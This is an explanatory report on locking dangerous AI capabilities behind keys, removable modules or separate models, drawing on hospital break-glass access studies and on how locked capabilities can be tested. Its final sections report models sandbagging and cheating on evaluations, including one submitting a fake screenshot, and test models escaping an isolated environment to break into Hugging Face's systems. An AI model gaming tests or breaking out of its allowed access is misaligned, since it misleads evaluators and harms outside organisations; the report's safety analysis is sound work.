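El Feghali and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement showed no improvement. In a test of following instructions, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose above 85%, against about 15% for the public one. A model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies but could recall none of them without the key. Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step added about 5% to the computation for pre-training, and the public model needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

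The researchers then attacked the biography model with full access to its weights. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A partial key was almost useless unless it contained more than 90% of the correct swaps. A simple detector could identify many of the movable weights by their size, but not which ones belonged together.

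The fine-tuning result offers only limited reassurance about locked skills, because it was tested on invented biographies. Learning one invented person's job and salary doesn't help a model guess another's, so half of the biographies contain no clues to the rest. But practice at exploiting one kind of software flaw may well help with another, so an attacker with some examples of a skill might bring back much more than those examples contain. El Feghali and colleagues did not try this attack on a skill, and they offer no mathematical proof of security. They also list attacks they left for later work, such as a structured search for the right swaps.

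The key for the larger model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and the researchers estimate that a model with 100 billion weights would need about 266 kilobytes. Either key is small enough to email in an emergency. But if the key leaked, or if officials released it widely during a crisis, the capability could not be locked again in any published copy of the model. Rearrangement could therefore work for a capability that its developer is willing to release once, but it is poorly suited to repeated emergencies.

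### Removable modules

If a developer can gather a dangerous skill into one part of a model, the developer can remove that part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) tested this idea in detail. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), controls which of the model's weights receive gradients, the calculations that determine how training adjusts each weight.

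Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core and puts several much smaller ones beside it, one for each restricted subject. When a signal h reaches the layer, every active block processes it, and the layer adds up the results:

output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h)

E₁ is the core, and the other Es are the small modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With four restricted subjects, a member of the public would get the settings 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A vetted virologist might get 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Multiplying a module's output by zero removes its contribution, regardless of the prompt.

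The modules specialise because of how GRAM routes the training data. Every batch of text carries a label, and the label decides which blocks run and which weights change. This differs from a "mixture of experts", a common design in which the model itself learns where to send each word. In the larger of the two main experiments, the rules were as follows:

- For ordinary text, the core runs and all the shared weights change. In 20% of these batches a randomly chosen small module also runs and changes, so that the core learns to work whether or not a module is on.
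- For virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module always changes, while the shared weights change only half the time. The other modules stay off.

The second rule is a compromise. Letting the shared weights learn from virology text makes the model better at virology but also leaves it with more virology knowledge when the module is off. Unlike a model trained on filtered data, a GRAM core has been trained on the restricted material, and only experiments can show how much it retains.

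#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues scored their models with a measure called the compute ratio. It starts from loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They trained an ordinary model on all the data as a baseline and tracked how its loss on each subject fell. To score another model on virology, they found the point in training at which the baseline had reached the same virology loss:

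compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the model's loss ÷ baseline steps in the full run

If the full run takes 10,000 steps and the baseline matches the other model at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. An ideal lock would score at least 1 on every capability the user is allowed to access and 0 on every locked one.

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small rise in loss can undo a large share of the training. If loss were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps, for example, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge.

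#### Children's stories

The first test used a model with 26 million weights and two million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four topics, including "Alien Encounters" and "Bygone Eras", stood in for restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which needs a separate training run for each combination of permitted topics, and with several methods that need less computation. The table's last column gives the score after an attacker fine-tuned the model on 128 short passages from each locked topic.

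| Method | Ordinary topics | Retained topics | Locked topics | Locked topics after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapter added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

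GRAM scored 0.95 on retained topics, compared with 0.96 for filtering, and needed one training run instead of five. Its locked topics were about as hard to recover as those removed by filtering, while the unlearned model returned almost to the baseline after a little fine-tuning.

A score of 0.77 on locked topics is far from zero, but filtering did no better. A story about aliens uses much the same language as any other story, so a model never trained on one can still predict most of its words. The test therefore shows that GRAM can imitate filtering, but it provides little evidence about whether either method could keep a dangerous skill out of reach.

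#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The ordinary data included scientific papers from other fields so that the scores would reflect knowledge of a subject, not just familiarity with the format of a paper.

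GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on ordinary text, retained subjects and locked subjects. To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from a locked subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning. But half a million tokens is a small amount, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited, and expect even filtered models to recover part of the capability under heavier training.

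An adapter added to a filtered model performed about as well as GRAM in this test. One difference appeared when the researchers switched on all four restricted subjects together. The adapters interfered with one another and scores generally fell, while GRAM's virology score held steady, even though its modules had never all run together during training. Because each of the four modules can be on or off independently, one GRAM model can offer 16 different combinations.

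GRAM also handled missing labels better. When only half of the training data had labels, it scored only 0.60 on locked subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Those two methods treated unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, so the core learned from them. GRAM ran all its modules on unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues suspect that the virology module, already specialised, learned most of the virology in those papers. A company training on trillions of tokens will mislabel some of them, so this could be GRAM's main practical advantage.

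A developer with good labels and a single emergency capability would gain less from GRAM. It could train the main model on filtered data, then train one adapter on the dangerous material and store that adapter separately. This is simpler than GRAM and worked nearly as well in these experiments.

#### Larger models

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training data for the larger ones. They kept virology available in every model and locked the other subjects. As the models grew, their scores on locked subjects fell further below the baseline, while scores on ordinary text and virology stayed high. At every size, GRAM and the adapters had results close to those of data filtering.

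Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of what a small model learns from a cybersecurity paper is general English, which it could have learned from other text. A large model already knows English well, so it learns more about cybersecurity from such papers and loses more when they are withheld. If this is right, locks of this kind should work better on larger models, where they are needed most.

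Locked subjects also became harder to recover as the models grew, but this trend is weaker evidence because the attacker had the same 512 sequences at every model size. If the other runs kept the proportions of the 800-million-weight run, those sequences equalled about 20% of the text that the smallest baseline was trained on for each restricted subject, and about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker could collect more text for a larger model.

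The evidence is also limited at the two largest sizes, where the team trained only one model of each kind. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology score jumped well above the trend, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line.

#### What a module leaves behind

Even a model with 5 billion weights is small compared with leading commercial models, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in models that large. Roland and colleagues also tested their models immediately after pre-training. Commercial developers then fine-tune their models, which could strengthen or weaken the separation.

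Loss is also an imperfect measure of dangerous skill. It averages over every word in a virology paper, including the routine ones, so a model could predict such papers rather badly and still know the one step an attacker is missing. Conversely, a module that lowers loss on virology papers may be no help to a laboratory in an outbreak. The experiments did not test any model on finding a software flaw or planning work with a virus.

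Some knowledge also belongs to several subjects. Altering a virus requires general molecular biology, which a developer would want to leave in the core for medical students and drug companies. Finding flaws in software draws on the same understanding as writing it well. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

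The safety of a locked module also depends on where the provider keeps it. Unlocking is quickest if all the modules stay on the server with their m values set to zero. The switch is then a setting much like the one that separates Fable from Mythos. It stops jailbreaks from reaching the module, but a thief who copies the server's files gets everything and can change the zeros to ones. If the provider stores the module offline, the same thief gets only the core, but unlocking takes longer because someone has to fetch the file and load it.

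The module still exists in either case. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had 49.2 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Its small size leaves far less data to guard than a whole model, but also makes it easier to smuggle out. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish the core as an open-weight model and withhold the module. If the module then leaked, everyone with a copy of the core could add it, and the developer could not undo the damage.

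### Separately trained models

The strongest separation comes from training two models, one on filtered data for everyday use and one on data that includes the dangerous material. The second model stays in storage until someone has permission to run it. The public model contains only what it could learn from the filtered data, so no prompt can retrieve the missing material, and anyone who steals the model has to train it in the dangerous skill using outside sources.

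The usual objection to filtering is the amount of computing it takes. A provider that wants to sell many combinations of capabilities must train a separate model for each, which is why GRAM needed only a fifth as much computing as filtering in a test with five combinations. An emergency scheme with one locked capability needs only two models, so GRAM would save at most about half. A developer can reduce the computing for filtering further by training a filtered model and then fine-tuning a copy on the dangerous material. Roland and colleagues tried this with the same total computing as a single ordinary run. In the 800-million-weight test, the copies performed about as well as separately filtered models.

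Running several models at once is expensive when some have few users, but an emergency model could stay in storage almost all the time. It would need computers to run on in an emergency, and its keepers would have to update it as the public model improved, or defenders would be left with an outdated one. A thief who reached the storage would get a model that works without the public one and has the capability already unlocked.

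## What happens to break-glass access in everyday use?

Detaching a refusal adapter takes a fraction of a second, so much of an emergency lock's protection has to come from the procedure for opening it. Hospitals have used such procedures for at least twenty years. A doctor who lacks permission to read a patient's record can override the system, read the record at once and answer for it later. This is called "break-glass" access, after fire alarms that are set off by breaking a pane of glass. In Norway, where researchers have counted the overrides, hospital staff came to use them hundreds of times a day for ordinary work.

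### The steps

Two sources describe the design in detail. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, explain how Google controls its own engineers' access to its systems. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, covers DIPS, the record system with the largest share of Norway's hospital market. The details vary, but a full procedure has roughly these steps:

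1. The organisation chooses who may break the glass. Google's advice is to limit this to the engineers responsible for keeping a service running. Hospitals have to include many more people, because almost any doctor may need to treat an unconscious stranger.
2. The user confirms their identity, often by typing a password again, and gives a reason. DIPS requires a written explanation for emergency access.
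3. The system warns the user that they lack permission, and it alerts security staff or adds the event to a list that they monitor.
4. The override opens a limited area. Some record systems open one part of one patient's record and make the user repeat the procedure for the next part.
5. Access expires after a set time.
6. The system logs who opened what, when, and for what stated reason.
7. Someone reviews the log and follows up. Norway's code for information security in health care tells hospitals to treat every emergency override as an irregularity.

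Google engineers can bypass the company's network checks only from "panic rooms", which have extra controls on who can enter. The teams responsible for overrides also test them regularly to make sure they work.

The reason someone gives for using an override matters only if somebody can check it. At Google, a support worker who opens a customer's payment details can attach a case number, and software can then confirm that the case belongs to that customer. Barrett and colleagues say that free-text explanations would be much harder to check automatically. They also admit that a log can be nearly useless when an override opens something very general, such as a command line where an engineer can type anything. The log shows that a session began but not what the engineer did, and a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that record such sessions.

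Google usually leaves the review of overrides to the engineer's own team, which might go through recent cases at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a system they don't need. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may do only one or two odd things in each part of the company. When engineers keep using break-glass access for the same task, Google takes it as a sign that the task needs a safer, ordinary tool. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, "audits can become rubber stamps, and breakglass use can become an everyday occurrence".

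### Acting alone or with a second person

In most hospital systems, users authorise their own overrides. This is fast and works when nobody else is available, but any check on the user's judgement comes afterwards.

The alternative is to require a second person's approval first. This catches honest mistakes, and an attacker who has taken over one employee's account must also deceive or compromise another employee. Google uses it for some very unusual actions that have no established procedure. Barrett and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The first is that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a colleague standing over the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. The second is that if everyone uses the same type of office computer, an attacker who can break into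 one can probably break into several. Very risky operations can therefore also require the user to confirm the request on a separate, better-protected phone. Splitting a key among several holders is a stronger form of the same safeguard.

Hospitals have good reason to avoid second approvers, because a patient could die while a doctor waits for approval. Rostad, who studied access to Norwegian patient records for a doctorate, argues in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that having the information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis. As Hystad summarises her point, most safety-critical systems deny access in doubtful cases, while health care has to allow it.

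### Norway's two buttons

The best-known evidence on overuse comes from *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006), which examined the access logs of a hospital record system. Overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Nobody could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons given for overrides were uninformative or came from a ready-made list.

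*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that 12,298 people, about 45% of users, did so. The paper credits these numbers to Rostad and Edsberg, so they come from the same log and don't independently confirm the finding. If 12,298 people were 45% of users, the system had about 27,000 users, which is a lot for one hospital, so 12,298 may have been the total number of users.

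Norwegian record systems have two kinds of override: a general one for legitimate but unforeseen work that the normal permissions don't cover, and a separate one for real emergencies. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half the patients had emergencies, or that staff falsely claimed they did. In DIPS, staff call the general override the green light and the emergency one the blue light. To use the green light, they pick a reason from a list and can add a comment. Access lasts one day by default, though users can extend it themselves. The blue light usually opens all of a patient's medical data, but hospitals can exclude some documents, such as psychiatric notes.

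Staff use the two very differently. Hystad reports that Rostad's later work covered eight hospitals in central Norway, where in one month staff used the general override 54,096 times, for 17% of all record views, and the emergency override 67 times. Hystad's own data come from the Sørlandet hospital trust in southern Norway, for August and September 2013. They show 33,577 overrides, about 550 a day:

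| Reason for the override | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency (blue light) | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

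Most of these overrides were for office work. The trust's 588 secretaries made about a third of the total, averaging 20 each over the two months, while its 452 senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

At five minutes per case, checking every general override would take about 2,800 hours, or eight or nine people working full-time for those two months. Checking the 180 emergency overrides would take 15 hours. Emergency overrides stayed rare enough to review, probably because staff had an easier button for everything else. Staff may have used the general override in some real emergencies, and the count doesn't show how many of the 180 emergency overrides were justified.

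### Genetic reports in Porto

Hospital S. João in Porto, the second-largest hospital in Portugal, tried a narrower barrier. A 2005 law restricted access to genetic information, and the hospital authorised 11 doctors to read reports that contained it. From May 2009, any other doctor who clicked on such a report saw a warning and could either turn back, or break the glass and give a reason. The system emailed a weekly summary to the doctor's superior. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues analysed the first 15 weeks in *From Legislation to Practice*.

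Doctors outside the authorised group tried to open a report 385 times. They went ahead in 208 cases (54%) and gave up in the rest. Half of those who went ahead chose "urgency" as the reason, 32% wrote their own, and 18% said they should belong to the authorised group.

Farinha and colleagues conclude that the barrier prevents accesses that nothing else would have stopped. They report that accesses by unauthorised doctors fell from 17 per 100 genetic reports in 2008 to 11 per 100 in the same weeks of 2009. The 2009 figure appears to include attempts that doctors abandoned, and without those it was about 6 per 100. But the number of such accesses rose slightly, from roughly 186 to 208, while the number of reports tripled. Whether the warning worked therefore depends on whether demand would have grown with the number of reports, which is plausible but unproven.

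It is also unclear who turned back. Some of the 177 cases presumably involved idle curiosity, which the hospital wanted to stop. In others, doctors may have needed the report but disliked the warning, or mistaken it for a software fault and tried again, as Farinha and colleagues suspect happened early on. At least 51 of the 130 doctors involved went ahead on one occasion and turned back on another, so the group doesn't divide neatly into doctors who needed the reports and doctors who were just curious.

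### Searching the log for misuse

Hospitals log far more record lookups than they can review. In October 2010, staff at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, looked up records more than a million times. Norwegian hospitals mostly made spot checks, often when a patient asked or was famous. Many checked only the overrides, but there were still too many to follow up systematically.

Software can narrow the search for misuse. In *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) used it to sort more than 60,000 accesses at a large German university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. Hospital staff and outside experts checked the results by hand, and the hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable cases instead of a random sample.

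*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) profiled how each user at the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital, broke the glass, and measured how far each profile differed from those of the user's peers. The hospital's experts found the profiles easy to understand and helpful for investigating suspicious behaviour. But if a whole department breaks the glass out of habit, habitual users look normal in this comparison, and so do snoops who are careful to break it no more often than their colleagues.

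A trial at Oslo University Hospital shows how much a search may miss. Software scored 7.3 million record look-ups for suspicion and gave 150 an especially high score. The hospital passed 29 to department heads. In a survey of 264 staff there, which Hystad also cites, 13.6% admitted reading confidential patient information without a professional reason. The two results measure different things, since the survey did not count separate incidents and the trial covered a limited set of look-ups. Still, Hystad is right to ask why the software found so few.

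Logging is also meant to deter improper access, but it sometimes deters staff from reading records they need for their work. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they professionally should have read. In a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers by Andresen and Aasland, 5.1% said they had ever held back in this way.

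### Abuse or bad rules?

Frequent overrides can mean that staff are abusing their access or that the normal rules are too strict for the work. Andresen and Aasland's survey found evidence of both. In it, 17.6% of respondents had read a record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they themselves didn't consider acceptable, and 26.5% said a lack of access had prevented them from doing their work.

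Strict rules are the better explanation for most of the Norwegian overrides. Secretaries answering letters from insurers were doing an ordinary task that the permissions failed to cover. Where the logged reasons were informative, Rostad and Edsberg could see ways to meet the same needs without an override, and Rostad's thesis concluded that permissions should follow the course of a patient's treatment. The surveys of snooping are weaker evidence of abused overrides than they look, because someone with wide normal permissions can snoop without overriding anything.

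The stated reasons may not always be accurate, though. A 2008 study at Rikshospitalet found that a third of the staff who overrode most often did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. When researchers interviewed 17 heavy users there, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said you get used to it. Hystad's panel of hospital staff ranked the lack of suitable reasons among their main problems, with the ease of choosing a wrong one just below it. So some staff at Sørlandet may choose "quality assurance", the most common reason there, just to get past the screen.

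The two explanations also interact. When overly strict rules lead hundreds of people a day to override the system for good reasons, the few who do it for bad reasons are hard to find. This makes abuse easier, even if the rules cause none of it.

Staff also push for easier access. After Sørlandet introduced a stricter system in 2012, users complained that constant overrides were cumbersome. The trust gave them wider normal permissions than it had first wanted, partly to reduce the complaints and partly because the software could not fit everyone's work. Hystad's panel suggested fewer clicks, access for longer than a day by default, and one standard reason for every record, which would make the log nearly worthless.

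Some US health systems make staff break the glass to open the record of any patient who is an employee or an employee's close relative. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has objected to this barrier. In *Are restrictions requiring "break-the-glass" EHR functionality to access employees' patient records necessary* (2025), it points out that US privacy law does not require the barrier for all these records ("EHR" means electronic health record). It advises health systems to keep it only for employees who ask for it, because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The AMA still considers break-glass useful for protecting sensitive records that outsiders open, for example in another organisation's emergency department. The AMA has an interest in saving doctors' time, but its advice fits the Norwegian evidence that a barrier people meet constantly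 stops working as a warning.

### From patient records to dangerous capabilities

A doctor who opens a record without good reason exposes one patient. The harm can last, and Stark and colleagues call some of it irreversible, but it is limited. The log records who opened which file, so the hospital can discipline the doctor and inform the patient. Someone who gets a working exploit from an unlocked model can copy it to people who appear in no log. A review the following week might identify who used the emergency access, but by then there would be no way to get the exploit back.

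Medicine cabinets are a closer parallel than patient records. Many hospitals keep drugs on the ward in computerised cabinets that often release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription. A nurse can override the cabinet in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 publications on these cabinets. In one of them, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2023) warn that frequent overrides outside emergencies endanger patients and contribute to medication errors. They don't measure how often this happens, but an override skips a check that could have caught the wrong drug, and reviewing the override afterwards can't undo a dose the patient has already taken.

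A weekly email to a superior can deter hospital staff from misusing emergency access, because most of them have a job and a professional licence to lose. A thief with a stolen key or a foreign intelligence officer has little to fear from it. For dangerous AI capabilities, most of the protection therefore has to come from the steps taken before the model answers.

A second approver is the clearest candidate for an added safeguard. Hospitals mostly do without one because minutes matter, but an AI emergency will often allow more time. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, and a 15-minute wait for an on-call approver would have taken about 0.3% of that time. The approver would need to know enough to question the request and be independent enough to refuse it, even when it comes from a senior official during a crisis.

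A narrow scope should carry over as well, but with extra work. A hospital override typically gives access to one patient's record, while reattaching a removable module restores a whole subject, such as virology, much as Google's broadest overrides give access to a whole command line. The provider would have to add limits in software around the model, for example by letting the model examine only files and network addresses that belong to the victim. The provider could also release a description of a flaw and a proposed fix but hold back a working exploit until a second person had reviewed it. This would slow down some defenders, because they will need the exploit to test their fix.

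Much as Google uses case numbers, a provider could ask a defender for an incident number from a national cyber response team. The provider's software could then confirm with that team that the incident exists and that the defender works for the victim. This is stronger evidence than a typed claim of emergency, but the check fails if the response team is overwhelmed or is itself under attack, so a person would still need to decide in those cases.

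Logging is in some ways easier for AI. The provider of a hosted model can keep every request and answer, so reviewers can see what happened in a session, not just that it took place. But they may need a lot of expertise to judge a long technical exchange, and an AI agent can take thousands of steps in a weekend. The developer of an open-weight model gets no log when others run it.

Reviewers should also look for emergencies in which nobody used break-glass access. If logging deters some clinicians from opening records they ought to read, the certainty of an investigation may also deter a hospital's security staff from unlocking a dangerous capability. A provider could reduce this hesitation by promising that nobody will lose access for an honest mistake about an emergency. An attacker could try to exploit that promise, so it should cover only users the provider can identify.

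The Norwegian figures also suggest that an emergency switch can be kept rarely used by giving people another route for ordinary work. In AI, trusted access is the equivalent of the green light. Models have often refused legitimate security requests, so if a provider offered an easy emergency unlock without fixing those refusals, people would probably use it for everyday work. Hospitals can also respond to overuse by widening normal permissions, as Sørlandet did, and an AI provider can do the same for log analysis or malware forensics. Doing so for the most dangerous capabilities would mean giving up the lock, so some legitimate users would have to go without them.

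Even a rarely used emergency override may be used too often to protect a dangerous AI capability. Sørlandet had 180 emergency overrides in two months, or about three a day, which is modest for an organisation with more than 6,000 users of its record system. At that rate, an AI provider would unlock a dangerous capability about 1,100 times a year. If 1% of those unlocks were wrongful, the wrong person would gain access about once a month.

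## Can a capability that is never used be tested?

Hospital staff who override a record system every day soon notice if the override stops working. A locked AI capability might sit unused for years, and it could fail without anyone noticing. Its keepers would be uncertain how strong the capability is, whether they can unlock it when they need it, and whether the system will behave safely afterwards. Each question needs its own kind of test, because a skilled hacking model is no use if nobody can load it, and a model that loads at once may still attack the wrong network.

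### How strong is the capability?

The developer of a locked model has the key and can unlock a copy and test it on tasks. An outside auditor without the key has to elicit an ability that someone has deliberately hidden. Even with the key, testers may miss a prompt, a tool or a training method that would have revealed more of the model's ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models in 2024 to study the auditor's problem, which they compare to Volkswagen's hiding of its cars' emissions. For the coding version, they fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on solutions by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, and on poor solutions from a model with one billion weights. The locked model gave the good kind of answer only when the password appeared before and after a problem. The researchers made similar models for mathematics, multiple-choice exams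 and explaining mistakes in code.

They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. Examples from a subject that had never been locked recovered much less of the hidden skill.

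Recovery was less successful in three situations:

- **The examples were poor.** Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often much worse than they did with the password. More examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 test in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers.
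- **The hidden skill was better than the examples.** The model that explained coding mistakes had learned by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good answers. Imitating reference explanations never brought it back to its full level.
- **There were no examples, and the model almost never got an answer right.** The researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill at coding and explaining mistakes, but worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated one so bad at mathematics that it produced few correct answers to reward.

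These conditions probably apply to the capabilities that most need a lock. If a model can do something no human expert can, nobody can write good examples of it. A developer may also make its lock much harder to break. In a small test on models with 18 million weights, locks built in from the start of training could still be opened, but took two to four times as many examples as locks added afterwards. So an auditor who fails to find a hidden capability has not learned much. It would be better for the developer to unlock the model for the auditor under supervision.

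A model might also hide an ability without anyone having trained it to, which researchers call sandbagging. *Progress Report* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, describes how METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning this way depends on reasoning that reviewers can read and trust, and METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

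The same review caught GPT-5 cheating many times, and cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts METR's later finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that was supposed to update a web app submitted a screenshot of a fake version instead. If testers missed such cheating, defenders could end up relying on a capability the model does not have.

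Some models are now too strong for the available tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Developers can usually learn more about a model from how customers use it, but those who kept a capability locked for emergencies would have only their own tests, and might not know how dangerous it was.

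### Will it work when someone needs it?

Equipment that sits idle most of the time, such as fire pumps and backup generators, can break without any sign until someone tries to use it. An emergency capability could fail in the same way if a security certificate expired, if the only person who knew the procedure changed jobs, or if an updated server could no longer load an old module.

Suppose these hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that each test finds and repairs any failure. Shortly after a test, the equipment almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed then rises by roughly λ each month until the next test. If the time between tests is T and an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the average chance of failure is about half the final value:

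average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If λ is 0.02 a month, or one failure every 50 months on average, yearly tests give 0.02 × 12 / 2 = 0.12, a 12% chance that the capability won't work when needed. Monthly tests cut this to 1%. The approximation is good when λT is small. For yearly tests, it slightly overstates the average chance, which is nearer 11%. Just before the next yearly test, the chance that the capability won't work is about 21%.

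Nobody knows the value of λ for an AI lock, and its keepers could estimate it only slowly from drills. If each drill has a probability p of failing, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 drills without a failure, the keepers could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years of monthly drills.

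Nuclear power plants use emergency diesel generators to cool their reactors if the electricity grid fails. According to failure data that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007, about 0.5% of attempts to start one fail. About 0.3% of generators that start then fail in the first hour, and about 0.08% fail in each hour after that. A generator therefore has a 2% to 3% chance of failing at some point during a day-long blackout. In 1988 the regulator set reliability targets of 95% or 97.5% for each generator, depending on the plant.

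These estimates are good because American plants have roughly 200 such generators and usually test each one every month, for about 2,400 starts a year. A developer that tested one emergency capability every month would have 12 results a year. It could perhaps pool them with other developers' results, but their locks might have little in common.

Good test results also don't guarantee good performance in a disaster. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the available generators started after an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami left only one of the plant's 13 generators supplying power. Two generators that each fail 5% of the time would fail together only 0.25% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but a flood can stop both. Similarly, an attacker who is taking down hospitals might also take down the phone network, the provider's login system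 or the cloud service that runs the emergency model.

A drill is usually easier than a real emergency in other ways too. The organisers tend to schedule it when the right people are available, and they have to help one pretend victim rather than hundreds of real ones who disagree about who should be helped first. The problem is also probably one that somebody has already solved. Unannounced drills at night or during holidays would test staff availability more realistically, but organisers can't rehearse the response to an undiscovered software flaw.

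Each model update also makes some earlier test results out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so monthly drills on the first would have produced about five results before the second came out. Five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Results for the people, the approval rules and the storage still apply after an update, since these may stay the same, but the keepers can't assume that the new weights will load, perform or behave as the old ones did.

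An AI model is in one respect easier to keep ready than a backup generator, because a stored file doesn't wear out. Most failures would probably come from the people and software around the model, and testers can find many of those failures without unlocking anything dangerous.

### Is it safe to unlock?

Testing an emergency capability can cause harm. An OpenAI test led to the Hugging Face intrusion. For that test, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk requests. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

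OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with only a restricted connection for installing software, but the models found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI thinks the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its security staff noticed the unusual activity, and the company later shut down and encrypted the research prototype. It also tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat.

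Arnold and Llerena note that in July OpenAI had not yet said how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how strongly the instructions had pushed the models to succeed, or how long the company took to notice. Better engineering might prevent another escape if the environment was weak, but if it was strong, the incident is more worrying for anyone who hopes to unlock an even more capable model for testing. The models had to find a previously unknown software flaw to get out, which suggests that the environment wasn't trivial to escape.

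Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar accidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is standard for such tests, Anthropic had removed the cyber safeguards.

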